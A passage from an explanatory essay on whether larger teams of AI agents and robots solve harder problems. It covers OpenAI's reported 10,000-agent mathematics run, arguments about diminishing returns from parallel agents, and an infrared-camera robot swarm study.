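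The agents worked in several groups and could communicate within them. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the question and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, and wrote new prompts based on them. In TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". This way, a group could benefit from the others' work without reading all their messages.

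While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, each would have sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. That is too few for each agent to have messaged every other agent separately even once, which would take about 100 million messages.

But OpenAI does not disclose how long the messages were, how many agents received each one, who could write to whom within a group, or whether the agents shared files. If messages averaged 200 tokens and each had one reader, an agent would have read about 54,000 tokens of messages on average in 88 hours. If every message went to all 10,000 agents, each would have had 540 million tokens to read. The actual figure is probably much closer to the lower one, but the published totals are not enough to determine how much bandwidth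 the team used or whether more would have helped.

It is equally hard to tell how much team size mattered. OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that could not communicate. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI switched to a version with more training during the run. The agents also received the solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had solved in about 50 hours.

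The token budget was exceptional too. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost about $6.5 million.

### Do more agents solve harder problems?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that the main benefit of parallel agents is solving many problems faster, and that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. His charts compare the gains measured in experiments with the far larger gains assumed in models of an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then extrapolated to a billion. He adds that there is less experimental data than he would like and that new evidence may change his conclusion.

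He also cites OpenAI's internal figures, which show 124 times as many tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times as many experiments. These figures are weak evidence about team size, because a researcher can use more tokens by letting one agent think for longer, and the number of experiments may depend on how many computers are free to run them.

In Toby Ord's analysis, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to achieve the same performance, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents had the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that rate held, 100 agents would match one agent with 9 to 25 times the tokens, and 10,000 agents would match one with 81 to 625 times. The returns diminish but don't stop, and Ord had hoped they would diminish faster, because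 he thinks the measured rate makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

The ARC-AGI-3 results contradict Naam's view, at least for small teams. Teams of five usually solved a game that 64 single agents had failed. Speed alone can't explain this, because a single agent allowed five times the usual number of moves never had a success rate above 10% on any level compared in that game. Returns also hadn't begun to diminish, since the solve rate per member was about 1.5 percentage points with three agents and 1.6 with five.

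Other parts of the study fit Naam's argument better. Teams of five never solved 21 of the 25 games, and Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. Improving the model helped more than connecting five weaker agents. Park and colleagues also warn that returns may diminish beyond five agents, and Naam's argument is about much larger teams.

Returns can also diminish because some work has to wait for other work to finish. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates projects in which each step builds on earlier ones. A typical project has about 723 steps arranged in 17 layers. Near the start, about five in six new steps improve on the step they build on. In the deepest layer only about one in three does, and each takes ten times as long. If each step needs one agent, a team of 1,000 would always have idle members, and more bandwidth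 would not give them work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies a similar argument to research in general, saying that a forecast has to consider how much research effort people or machines can use at once, as well as how much they can produce.

### Robots that watch one another

Robots can avoid the shared radio channel if they only need to know where their neighbours are. *Infra-Swarm* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) equips wheeled robots with an infrared lamp and four cameras that together cover every direction. Filters block almost all other light, so a neighbour appears as a bright spot. The spot's position in the image gives the neighbour's direction, and its brightness gives the distance, because a lamp twice as far away looks a quarter as bright. The distance estimates were off by 2.8 centimetres on average. The robot also estimates its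 neighbour's speed by tracking the spot from image to image.

In the main test, a person steered one robot and four others followed it around a 6-by-8-metre arena for two minutes. Using only images from its cameras, each follower kept its distance from close neighbours, matched their speed and stayed near the group. The robots stayed about a metre apart on average.

One lamp can signal to every robot that sees it, and lamps in different directions appear in different parts of the image, so they don't interfere as overlapping radio signals can. Each new robot also brings its own cameras, so the capacity to observe grows with the team, contrary to premise 3. Chen and colleagues add that one pass over an image detects all visible neighbours, however many there are. When robots instead take turns on a radio channel in a fixed rotation, delays grow only in proportion to the number of robots, so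 Chen and colleagues exaggerate when they write that taking turns makes delays grow exponentially.

A camera shows a neighbour's position and movement, but not what the neighbour saw behind a wall, which area it plans to search next or what an operator has just told it to do. The researchers therefore made the lamps blink in a code. Each frame has 11 bits, seven of which carry content, and the lamp sends every frame five times to guard against errors. At ten bits a second, seven bits of content take 5.5 seconds, and the 800-bit position report from the earlier radio example would take more than ten minutes.

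Seven bits are still enough to choose one of 128 preset commands. In a test, a leader used its lamp to signal two followers to spread out, gather and return to their original spacing. A drone that needed to describe something unexpected would have to use a radio or a very long series of flashes.

Observation also requires a clear view. A nearby robot can hide one further away. This does little harm in a flock, where each robot responds mainly to its nearest neighbours, but it matters more if the hidden robot has new information. Chen and colleagues tested only five robots indoors, where the lamps were visible up to 10 metres away. In much larger swarms, they expect lamps to overlap in the image and blinking codes to collide. Outdoors, sunlight, fog and reflections could cause further errors.
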